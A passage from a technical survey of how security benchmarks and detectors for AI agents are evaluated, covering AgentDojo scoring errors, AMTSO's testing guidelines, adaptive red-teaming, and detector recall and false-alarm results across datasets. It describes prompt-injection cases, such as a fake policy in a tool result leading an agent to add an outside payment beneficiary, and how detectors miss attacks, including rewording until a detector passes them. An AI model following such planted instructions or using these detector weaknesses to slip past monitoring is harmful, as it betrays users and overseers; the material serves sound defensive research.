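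The published total for OpenClaw is also wrong. Its two model metrics are both 0, so their average should be 0 instead of 25, and the total should be 9.8 instead of 15.5. Chen's slides for the IETF's 126th meeting, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, give different totals again (9.09 for OpenClaw and 57.06 for Hermes) and list weights that add up to 102%. Errors like these are easy to fix in a first draft, but anyone citing the scores now should know about them.

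### A procedure for security products

The Internet-Draft treats any detector as part of the agent, so when an attack fails, the score doesn't show whether the detector or the model stopped it. False alarms don't affect the score. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security vendors and testing companies, has written guidelines for testing the security product itself. The product could be a text detector, a gateway that checks tool calls, or a control inside the agent framework. AMTSO adopted the guidelines on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents* page, but the details here are from the June draft, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026).

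The tester first runs each attack with the product switched off. If the attack can't cause harm then, it is not a valid test of the product. This check would have caught the undelivered attacks that Shaw found. AMTSO suggests repeating the check after the main test, in case a model update has changed the agent.

The tester then assigns each protected run to one of six outcomes:

- The product prevented the harm.
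- The product detected the attack, but the harm still happened.
- The model refused without help from the product.
- The model remarked that something looked suspicious, but nothing blocked the action.
- The attack succeeded and the product missed it.
- The tester can't determine what happened.

AMTSO gives credit for protection at any point before the harm. In the earlier email example, a detector that flags message seven earns credit if the framework then drops the message, and a filter that stops the contract from being sent also earns credit. A trace detector that scores only finished sessions could at best get "detected but not prevented". For attacks over several turns, the tester should score the full sequence, not each message separately.

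The baseline check is harder to interpret when attacks work only some of the time. If a planted email succeeds in four of ten runs without the detector, a single failure with the detector on is weak evidence that the detector stopped it, because the email would have failed about 60% of the time anyway. The tester needs the detector's logs, or enough runs to compare success rates with and without the detector. The check also makes the set of valid attacks depend on the agent's model, so two vendors whose products protect different models could both follow the guidelines and still be tested on different attacks.

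In its draft, AMTSO asks testers to measure false positives on legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as an authorised bulk export to an approved internal address, and to report them separately. It also warns testers against using a set of attacks that favours one vendor, model or agent framework. But it doesn't ask vendors to disclose which tools or datasets they trained a detector on. Readers of a test report might therefore not know when a product has done well on tools its detector was trained on.

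| What to fix | Han and colleagues | AMTSO, June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | General disclosure of what was tested | Name, version where available, and sampling settings |
| Framework version | General disclosure, as above | Framework and version |
| Toolset | General disclosure of the environment | Tools, argument formats, permissions and data sources |
| Attacker's budget | Five rounds in one test, otherwise open | Open |
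| Scoring rule | Pass rates with adjustable weights | Six outcomes, with results for each category of attack |
| Repeats | None specified | Repeated runs where results vary, with the number left to the tester |
| Harmless tasks | None | Recommended, with separate results |

Commercial laboratories have started testing such products too. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a test plan from March that follows AMTSO's older standard for anti-malware testing. NSS Labs has proposed a framework for testing AI guardrails. According to SecurityBrief UK, it covers threats in inputs, data leaks in outputs and safeguards for agents.

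### Shared test software

Researchers can also make results comparable by using the same software. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, separates a test into a task, a "solver" that runs the agent, and a scorer. CAISI adapted AgentDojo to run in Inspect, fixed bugs in its attack scenarios, and added new attacker goals such as running a downloaded program. Results from this version may therefore differ from results from the original, so testers should report the benchmark's version as well as the agent's.

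*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) extends Inspect to multi-agent systems. It divides an experiment into six parts: the agents and their connections, the task, the attack, the defence, the order in which agents act, and the scoring. A researcher can change one part in a configuration file without changing the other five. The attack settings include the attacker's knowledge and budget, which neither of the written procedures fixes. In ORBIT, a "turn" is a single tool call, not a user message.

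A judge model gives each of the n agents a compromise score Cᵢ, which is 0 for refusing the attack, 0.5 for planning harmful steps and 1 for carrying them out. ORBIT then calculates two results:

propagation depth = (1/n) Σᵢ Cᵢ

attack success = 1 if any Cᵢ = 1, otherwise 0

If one of three agents forwards a contract, another only plans to help, and the third refuses, the propagation depth is 0.5 and the attack counts as a full success. Under this rule, adding agents gives an attack more chances to succeed, so success rates should be compared using the same number of agents. ORBIT also measures how much a defence reduces the completion of harmless tasks.

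The framework can test detectors as well as agents. Hagag and colleagues compared a monitor that checks each action separately with a guardian agent that also considers the history. On a coding task, each lowered a compromised agent's attack success rate by 60 points, but neither gave measurable protection when agents colluded. A certificate based on only one of these threats would therefore mislead readers about the other. The attacks were fixed templates, so the 60-point reduction may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

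PIArena is a common platform for prompt-injection attacks and defences. Berkeley's AgentBeats uses an agent as the tester, which could make it easier to test agents built on different frameworks. But the tester's own model and instructions would then also have to be held constant.

Testing every model inside Inspect's standard agent loop makes the models easier to compare, but it doesn't remove framework effects, so an office that uses another framework would still have to run its own test.

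### What public bodies and developers have published

NIST's recent publications are not procedures for testing agents against attacks. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports on a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models, open for comments until the end of March 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) provides a draft taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, meant to support later standards and practice guides. According to NIST (2026), the taxonomy focuses on agentic systems and is open for comments until 18 December. In January 2026, CAISI asked for evidence on agent security that could inform future measurement methods and guidelines.

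The security foundation OWASP publishes a list of ten risks for agentic applications. UK AISI's *AgentThreatBench* turns two of them, goal hijacking and memory poisoning, into three runnable tests. It scores security and usefulness separately. One of its two hijacking tests uses tools for sorting email, and the other uses tools for customer support.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also says in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that many agent security issues lack standard benchmarks or methods of adversarial testing. It wants broader test suites, better automated attackers, and standard tests of reliability on sensitive tasks when no attacker is present. These reliability tests would help supply the missing harmless workload.

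### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks gives every agent the same, repeatable test. But the set goes stale as attackers change their methods, and developers can train on it if it is public. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, 2026) lists this staleness as one of three main problems for security evaluations, alongside flaws in the benchmarks and uncertainty when agents run.

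Testing an agent only against old attacks can understate how vulnerable it is, as CAISI found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing AgentDojo attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks using some of the office suite's tasks and tested them on others, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three suites. The model is old, but the problem applies to any agent whose developers have already seen the test.

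An adaptive test avoids much of this problem, but its result depends on the attacker's skill and persistence. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, for example, the success rate was still rising when the attackers ran out of rounds. Large competitions have the same difficulty. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes over 400 people making more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models. They broke every model at least once, which isn't surprising with an average of over 19,000 attempts per model. Differences in success rates between models are more informative, provided each model attracted attackers of similar skill.

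In the competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A fixed test built from attacks on the most robust models available should therefore be harder to pass than one built from attacks on an easy target, though it would still need to be replaced regularly.

Keeping the test data private makes it harder to train on. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas. Private data can still become outdated, and outsiders can't inspect it for errors like those Shaw found.

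Testers could also standardise the attacker by giving the same attacking model the same instructions and number of attempts against every agent. They could then report the success rate after one, five and 25 attempts, instead of only the final rate. This would make adaptive results much easier to compare, but developers could tune their agents to resist that particular attacker, and better attacking models would soon replace it. The most useful report would probably include a fixed test for comparing agents and a dated adaptive test for estimating how well they would resist a determined attacker. A report on a detector would also have to state whether the attacker could see its alarms, because an attacker who can see them can keep rewording an email until the detector lets it through.

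## Text detectors tested on datasets and tool outputs they were not trained on

If a vendor doesn't disclose a detector's training data, a buyer can't tell whether a high score shows that it recognises attacks in general or only that the test items resembled that data. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a small language model fine-tuned to label text reached 100.0% accuracy when a random 10% of the data served as the test set. Accuracy was 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to types absent from training. The prompts came from shared templates, and 70.1% of the items in the random test set began with the same 50 characters as an item in the training data.

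Two longer studies tested detectors on data that differed more from their training data. Fomin left whole datasets out of training and used them for testing, and Liu ran other developers' finished detectors on the outputs of agents' tools.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The texts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, indirect prompt injections, and harmless material such as business emails. Most of the paper's detectors are probes that read a model's hidden state at the end of the user's message.

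In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a researcher shuffles all the texts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. The researcher repeats this until every part has been the test set. Each dataset contributes to all five parts, so a probe tested on emails from LLMail-Inject has already trained on thousands of others from the same competition. Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this:

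1. Set aside one whole dataset, such as LLMail-Inject.
2. Train a new probe on all the other datasets.
3. Test that probe on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been the test set once.

Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, so the procedure needed 17 probes. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out. The drop did not appear on the official test sets that come with six of the datasets, where AUROC was 0.997, because they contain the same kinds of text as the training sets. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other models, which all scored above 0.99 under cross-validation. With datasets left out, AUROC was lower by 8.0 points for Gemma 3 27B, 15.4 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 16.5 for Qwen 3.5 2B.

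Results on the Enron dataset, a collection of business emails, show what the gap could mean for an office assistant. A probe trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of the official Enron test set, while a probe trained without any Enron emails flagged 17.4% of Fomin's Enron sample. A ready-made probe installed in an office would be like the second one, because its training data would not include that office's emails.

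Enron contains no attacks and LLMail-Inject contains only attacks, so neither dataset has an AUROC of its own, and Fomin has to pool the scores of all 17 probes to calculate an overall AUROC. The probes were trained separately and may score texts on different scales, which would lower the overall AUROC even if each probe ranked texts well. The best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so shifting scores are also a problem for a company that has to choose one threshold in advance.

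### Dataset identity and shortcuts

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of values, mostly zero, that people can often interpret. It was right 89.1% of the time using raw hidden states, and guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. A probe could therefore learn that texts formatted like Enron emails are safe without learning much about attacks. This shortcut doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes in more balanced proportions.

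To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, wⱼ, with its weight after leaving out dataset i:

retention rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when all datasets are present, and its lowest weight when any one is removed is 1.8. Its retention is then 0.9. If its weight instead falls to 0.1 without LLMail-Inject, its retention is 0.05, and the classifier relied on it mainly because of LLMail-Inject. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma. On Llama, the count would be 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 with a cut-off of 0.7.

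Removing all 14 of these shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and the retention measure is more useful for flagging individual features than for explaining the drop.

Fomin also tried seven remedies, including training the probe against an opponent that tries to identify the dataset, giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and deleting shortcut features. The overall changes ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the hidden state that best identified the dataset. Recall on LLMail-Inject rose by 21.4 points, but recall on InjecAgent fell by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. At least in this model, the information that identifies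 a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so deleting the first can also weaken attack detection.

### Results for emails and tool outputs

Fomin's averages combine very different results for indirect injection. On Llama 3.1 8B, with the test dataset left out of training, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent and 71.4% of those in LLMail-Inject. Its accuracy was 63.1% on BIPIA, where 95% of the texts contain attacks. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) introduced BIPIA, which places instructions in material such as emails, tables and code to measure whether language models obey them. Researchers now often use it to test detectors.

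InjecAgent is the only dataset in Fomin's "agentic" category, so the 98.9% covers only one style of attack through tool responses. The result also depends on the model. The probe caught nearly all the InjecAgent attacks on Llama 3.1 8B but none on Qwen 3.5 2B. On Llama 3.3 70B, recall was 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on which layer's hidden state the probe used.

Fomin also compared the Llama 3.1 8B probe with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (a small classifier for prompt attacks), Llama Guard, and Llama 3.1 8B prompted to act as a judge. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the other detector's false-positive rate on purely harmless datasets. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught.

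| Compared with | False-positive rate | Indirect injection: other detector | Indirect injection: probe | InjecAgent: other detector | InjecAgent: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4 | 37.3 | 20.5 | Not tested | 24.3 |
| Llama Guard | 3.0 | 27.4 | 60.4 | Not tested | 87.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 4.4 | 7.1 | 64.9 | 21.5 | 94.5 |

Fomin concludes that the probe outperforms Llama Guard, the judge and Prompt Guard 2 on indirect and agentic attacks. The results support this for the first two, but Prompt Guard 2 caught more indirect injections than the probe at the strictest threshold, which is probably the most relevant one for an assistant that reads many harmless emails a day. The probe's high recall on InjecAgent also depends on accepting more false positives. It fell from 94.5% to 24.3% as the permitted false-positive rate fell from 4.4% to 0.4%.

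Hashmi and colleagues tested transfer between two of these datasets with a simpler detector based on word frequencies. When trained on LLMail-Inject, it had an AUROC of 0.572 on BIPIA, little better than guessing, compared with 0.904 when trained on BIPIA itself. The detector trained on BIPIA had an AUROC of 0.780 on LLMail-Inject. That figure is less certain because the LLMail-Inject test set had only 203 harmless emails, but transfer in one direction evidently doesn't guarantee transfer in the other.

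Performance fell even between phases of the same competition, LLMail-Inject. Hashmi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which emails would trigger a tool call. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.527 on a random split, but 0.077 when they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second. Choosing the best threshold on the second phase raised F1 only to 0.137. Tool calls were also rarer in the second phase (6.31% of emails instead of 11.11%), which tends to lower F1 by itself, but probably not by this much.

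### Building a test set by replaying tool calls

Most of Fomin's data consists of prompts and documents, but a detector that screens tool outputs receives records, lists and short confirmations, usually with field names and punctuation. Liu therefore built test sets from actual tool outputs.

Liu ran AgentDojo's correct sequences of tool calls in the clean environment and saved the 339 outputs, which were all harmless because no attacker had changed the data. Liu then put an attack in every place where AgentDojo allows one and ran the same calls again. No language model chose the calls, so the attack was the only difference between the two runs. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean version, and as harmless otherwise.

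In the earlier email example, `read_message(7)` would return the stranger's instruction only in the second run, so its output would count as injected. The output of `read_message(1)` would be the same in both runs, so it would count as harmless.

Liu first tried a simpler method, searching each output for the attack text. But AgentDojo writes its outputs in YAML, a text format for structured data that can split long passages across lines, so the search labelled every output containing AgentDojo's best-known attack as harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

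Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It has different tools and domains from AgentDojo, and its outputs are in JSON. Replaying the correct calls for 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no built-in place for an attacker to insert text, so Liu appended InjecAgent's 62 attack texts to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could plausibly control. This produced 584 injected outputs. For comparison, Liu tested the detectors on 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected texts from BIPIA.

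### Recall on one benchmark and the next

Liu tested fifteen released detectors and two language models acting as judges. The table gives results for seven of the detectors and both judges, in percent. Recall is measured at the threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on each benchmark. The last two columns give the share of tasks in which each detector, at its default threshold, flagged at least one harmless output.

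| Detector | Recall, BIPIA | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 17.5 | 67.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 28.9 | 6.7 |
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 59.8 | 20.9 |
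| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 69.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge | 14.9 | 57.4 | 54.3 | – | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 8.3 | 55.3 | 78.3 | – | 9.6 |

PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, more than any other detector, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, where it was one of the worst. A good score on one agent benchmark doesn't guarantee a good score on another either. Prismor caught 72.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 15.2% in τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% in AgentDojo and 95.2% in τ-bench.

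Liu measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of detectors. It is 1 if two benchmarks put every pair in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they always disagree. For rankings by recall, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. The value of 0.28 means that AgentDojo and τ-bench agreed on about 64% of the pairs. None of the three correlations was statistically significant, but with fifteen detectors the test could easily miss a moderate correlation. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the rankings do not agree closely than that they are unrelated.

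The low scores on BIPIA also reflect a disagreement about what counts as an attack. BIPIA includes planted instructions to perform unrelated but harmless tasks. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and none of the other approaches in Liu's breakdown caught more than 20%. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) left such instructions out of its BIPIA test because a detector arguably should give a low score to a request for a book recommendation. An office that publishes the assistant's summaries might still want these instructions caught, though they might not matter to one that cares only about stolen files.

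On both AgentDojo and τ-bench, the two judges had lower recall than the best dedicated detectors. Liu used only one prompt for them, but when Fomin tested four prompts on the same Llama model, recall on indirect injection ranged from 11.0% to 93.0%. With the highest-recall prompt, which told the model to act as a security analyst, the model also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

### False alarms and blocked tasks

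False-positive rates carried over between the two agent benchmarks much better than recall did, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The rates could still change a lot, as when Prismor flagged 6.5% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench. Testing on one set of tools is therefore a reasonable way to identify the detectors most prone to false alarms, though it predicts the number of false alarms poorly.

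Tests on ordinary prose were an even worse guide to false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. If the framework stopped at every alarm, ProtectAI v2 would make 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks and 80.3% of τ-bench's fail with no attacker present. PIGuard would block 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks, and Horizon-Labs would block none.

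PIGuard's high rate of blocked tasks and its low recall come from different thresholds, so a user would not face both at once. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks and flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same test set. Raising the threshold until the false-positive rate fell to 1% eliminated nearly all of its recall.

A company also has to choose its threshold before it knows what its tools will return. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless direct prompts, then used the same threshold on BIPIA's emails and tables. ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents, and Prompt Guard 2 86M flagged 14.5%. A Qwen2.5 7B judge flagged only 0.1% of them, but it missed 80.5% of attacks that told the model to encode, reverse or translate its answer. It usually scored those attacks higher than harmless documents (AUROC 0.909), so a lower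 threshold would have caught many more.

Extra training on harmless text can reduce false alarms, but the benefit may be narrow. Hashmi and colleagues' detector flagged 65.2% of NotInject, a set of harmless texts with suspicious words such as "ignore". After they added NotInject examples to the training data, it flagged 0.6%. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tried a similar remedy and tested it on two kinds of harmless text about security and AI. One detector's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on texts written for the benchmark, which resembled the added examples, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. Hashmi and colleagues' improvement may therefore be weak evidence of how their detector handles harmless text from other sources.

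### The effect of output format

Some false alarms come from the way a tool presents its data. When Liu removed the YAML field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones instead of 20.0%, with almost no change in recall at its default threshold. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text. Changing that label from "other" to "tool result" cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. Anyone who runs these detectors can make such changes easily, but switching to a mail client that formats its output differently could undo the improvement.

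A better format did not make the detectors good at telling attacks from harmless outputs. At a 1% false-positive rate, removing the field names raised PIGuard's recall on AgentDojo only from 2.1% to 3.0%. Sheltron's recall on AgentDojo was lower with the "tool result" label (20.1%) than with "other" (30.3%).

Shire and Kim made similar changes to harmless texts about security and prompting. They wrapped some in JSON, surrounded some with unrelated text, and began others with a line that looked like a system prompt. The detector that performed best on ordinary test data flagged 81% of the altered texts, compared with 38% of the larger set from which the originals came. The originals already contained suspicious vocabulary, so the 81% doesn't estimate how often the detector would flag ordinary tool outputs.

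*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared detection across page formats using 38,675 pairs of web pages. Each pair contains the same page with and without an injection, in several formats including HTML, Markdown and an accessibility tree, which outlines the page's text and controls. The team checked that the injection survived every conversion. GPT-5.5 detected injections better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in HTML, but Gemini did better in Markdown and accessibility trees. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.70% of attacks in its best single format and 87.68% when a detection in any of the three formats counted.

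Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector on all three formats. Its false-positive rate was 1.35% on HTML but 7.40% on Markdown, so training on all the formats didn't make it equally reliable across them. The best general model by F1, GPT-6 Astra, flagged 13.82% to 15.10% of the clean pages. The team initially found most of the pages through an existing classifier or a set of text patterns. Attacks that both missed are absent from the benchmark, which probably makes recall look better than it would be on the open web.

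### Training data and evidence of transfer

Liu next checked whether the test material appeared in the training data of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, whose developers had published enough about that data to allow the check. PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. It contained none of the attacks in the test half, which Liu used for the main results. But both halves come from the same source and place attacks in the same kinds of document, so PIGuard's 95.1% recall was measured on data similar to its training data. Including the training half in the evaluation raised recall only to 97.9%.

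The audit also made it possible to test whether PIGuard detects attack texts from its training data better than unseen ones. Its developers had trained it on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack texts, but as short prompts instead of parts of a tool's output. In τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those it had not. Training on an attack's text apparently gave no advantage when the text appeared inside a product record. With only nine unseen attack texts, the comparison could miss a modest benefit, but it makes it unlikely that PIGuard simply memorises attack phrases and finds them wherever they occur.

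Biswas found a related effect in ProtectAI v2. On harmless-sounding instructions that tried to take over the model's answer, the detector's average score was 0.523 when the instruction stood alone and 0.070 when it was inside a document. Length didn't cause the drop, because the score was 0.600 with 600 characters of neutral padding but 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text. The surrounding document can evidently stop a detector from flagging an attack that it would flag if the same words stood alone.

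Horizon-Labs provides the best evidence that a text detector can transfer. Its developers trained it partly on public datasets of instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the five relevant datasets and found no attack text from BIPIA or InjecAgent and no attack template from AgentDojo. Yet Horizon-Labs had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks, 82.2% and 100.0%, and flagged almost no harmless outputs. It detected these unfamiliar attacks in both YAML and JSON, so copying their text can't explain its success.

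According to Liu, a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. This explanation fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, but fits the other detectors less well. Sheltron caught only 20.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo, although its developers also report training on agent data. Prompt Guard 2 86M caught 69.4% with no documented training of that kind. The detectors also differ in size, architecture and the length of text they can read. Isolating the effect of the training inputs' form would require training two copies of the same detector on the same attacks, one with the attacks as short prompts and the other with the attacks inside tool outputs.

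Liu's audit searched for exact copies of attack texts, so it could have missed paraphrased attacks. It did not search for the benchmarks' tool names or harmless records, so Horizon-Labs' tool coverage is unknown. The result therefore supports transfer to new attack texts more firmly than transfer to new tools. The missing tool check matters less for a detector that reads one output than for the trace detectors in the next section, which can rely on the sequence of tools.

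Liu's tests used fixed attacks and simulated tools with fairly tidy outputs. On τ-bench, Liu chose both the attack texts and where to put them. An instruction to transfer money looks out of place at the end of a product name, but might be much harder to detect in a long customer review. The 100.0% recall therefore shows only that Horizon-Labs can recognise these attacks in that position, and other detectors could do better when the attacks are placed elsewhere.

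The AgentDojo results are also weakened by an incomplete set of harmless outputs. Each attack template changed 144 of the 339 outputs, which counted as injected, and the other 195 made up the harmless comparison set. That set left out the clean versions of the 144, which seem to be harder to classify correctly. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 100 of the 339 clean outputs but only 39 of the 195, so it must have flagged 61 of the missing 144 (42%). A threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on the 195 could therefore give a higher rate in use. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 at its default threshold, so its lead is less likely to depend on the missing outputs.

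## Trace detectors tested on new tools and on a second benchmark

A trace detector can use the names and order of the tools an agent calls. This helps while the tools stay the same, but if an office switches to another mail client, the tool names in its traces change. Abbasi and colleagues measured how much such a change matters and tested whether a detector trained on one benchmark works on another.

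### What earlier evaluations changed

Only five of the eleven evaluations in their audit include even a partial test on a second benchmark or source, and these tests often leave out something important. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), for instance, reports that its detector caught 86% of the anomalies in RAS-Eval, a collection of attacks on tool-using agents, and 92% of those in Who&When, a collection of failures in multi-agent systems. Both test sets consisted almost entirely of anomalies, so the results include no false-positive rate, and a detector that flagged every trace would have caught 100%.

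In the evaluations of two other detectors, Praetor and Skynet, the harmless traces came from different sources than the attacks or anomalies. A detector could therefore score well just by telling the sources apart. Fomin found the same risk in prompt datasets.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) used a second set of traces from the same agents and tools as the first. This suits its design, which learns what is normal for an agent from that agent's earlier legitimate runs. The system blocked 94.3% of successful injections in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, another benchmark of live attacks. A company that changed its tools would presumably have to collect new runs first.

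Some of the changes between training and test were also narrower than they sound. *TrajAD* (2026) held out a whole domain, but its detector looks for procedural mistakes, not attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) held out tasks for a detector that Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield. The table summarises their audit.

| Detector | Change between training and test | Second benchmark or source |
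|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | None | None |
| SentinelAgent | None | None |
| AgentDrift's simple baseline | None | None |
| DriftNet | New tasks | None |
| MCPShield | New tasks | None, although one test pools several sources |
| TrajAD | New domain, for procedural mistakes | None |
| Agent-Sentry | New tasks and a new style of prompt | Same agents and tools |
| Praetor | 20% of tools replaced, in harmless traces only | Harmless traces and attacks from different benchmarks |
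| Trajectory Guard | New sources of anomalies | Anomalies only |
| Skynet | New types of anomaly | Harmless and anomalous traces from different sources |
| LlamaFirewall | New collections of jailbreak prompts | Text classifier trained on Meta's data and tested on AgentDojo |

*AgentShield* (2026), which is not in the audit, describes a detector that learns from traps such as fake tools and fake credentials. The detector scored an F1 of 0.996 on held-out AgentDojo data and 0.990 on agents running unfamiliar models. The researchers also tried InjecAgent as a second benchmark, but current models refused nearly all of its attacks, so there was little for the detector to catch.

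### AgentDrift and DriftNet

Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on AgentDrift, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) describe as 12,536 synthetic traces with 71,024 labelled steps. The traces cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. These domains share no tools. Coding has 23 and the others have 20 each, for a total of 103.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote each of these traces in a single response, including the tool results and the label of every step, so no agent used tools to produce them. In one example, a bank customer asks for a loan and its fees. The fee lookup returns the fees, along with a fake policy that requires sending sensitive information to an outside address. The agent then adds that address as a payment beneficiary.

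The attacks succeed in 5,536 traces. Another 4,000 are ordinary and harmless, and in 1,500 the agent notices an attack and resists it. The remaining 1,500 are hard negatives, harmless traces with suspicious-looking content, such as a colleague's request to forward a report to the company's own audit address. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama, a large model, review the data, it rejected 1,494 of the hard negatives, usually because it mistook the harmless content for an attack.

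Their companion detector, DriftNet, converts the text of each step into 768 numbers with a ready-made sentence encoder. It adds four features that compare email addresses and links in the agent's arguments with the user's known contacts. A small transformer with fewer than two million trainable parameters processes the whole sequence. On held-out tasks, DriftNet caught 763 of 775 attacks and raised 14 false alarms on 947 other traces, for an F1 score of 0.983. It flagged none of the 218 attacks that the agent resisted.

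A baseline that used only six surface features, such as the number of suspicious keywords, caught 449 of the same 775 attacks. DriftNet's advantage was largest when the agent obeyed the attacker for one or two steps and then recovered: it caught 98.6% of those attacks, and the baseline caught 11.1%. The extra information in the text and sequence therefore helps on this dataset.

It is less clear what DriftNet learned. Each trace has an invented user with a company and contacts, and because of a fault in the generation process, many of these users appear in only one category of trace. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a lookup that finds a trace's user in the training data and assigns the trace that user's most common category. On AgentDrift's standard test set, the lookup correctly labelled 86.1% of traces as attacked or not, compared with 55.8% for always choosing "not attacked". It labelled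 86.9% correctly on the held-out tasks used to test DriftNet.

DriftNet also identified the exact step where the attack entered in 98.7% of attacked traces. Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that a user's identity cannot explain this result, because it does not determine which step contains the injection. However, someone who knew which of AgentDrift's three attack patterns a trace follows could identify the step 94.8% of the time by always choosing the most common step for that pattern. Outside the email domain, the user's identity often reveals the pattern. The researchers say that their results establish nothing about other generators or real agent traffic.

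### The detectors in the comparison

Abbasi and colleagues compared five trained detectors and two versions of AlignmentCheck. The AUROC figures below are for AgentDrift's standard test set, where every tool also appears in the training data.

| Detector | What it receives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | Ten numbers, such as the count of steps and the average length of tool results | 0.830 |
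| Combined model | The same ten numbers and a count of calls to each known tool | 0.879 |
| Sequence model | The same ten numbers and the tool names in order | 0.936 |
| Step-embedding model | The text of each step and features based on the user's contacts | 0.998 |
| Word-frequency model | All words in the steps, including any planted instruction | 0.999 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | The user's request, tool names and arguments | 0.856 |
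| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | As above | 0.817 |

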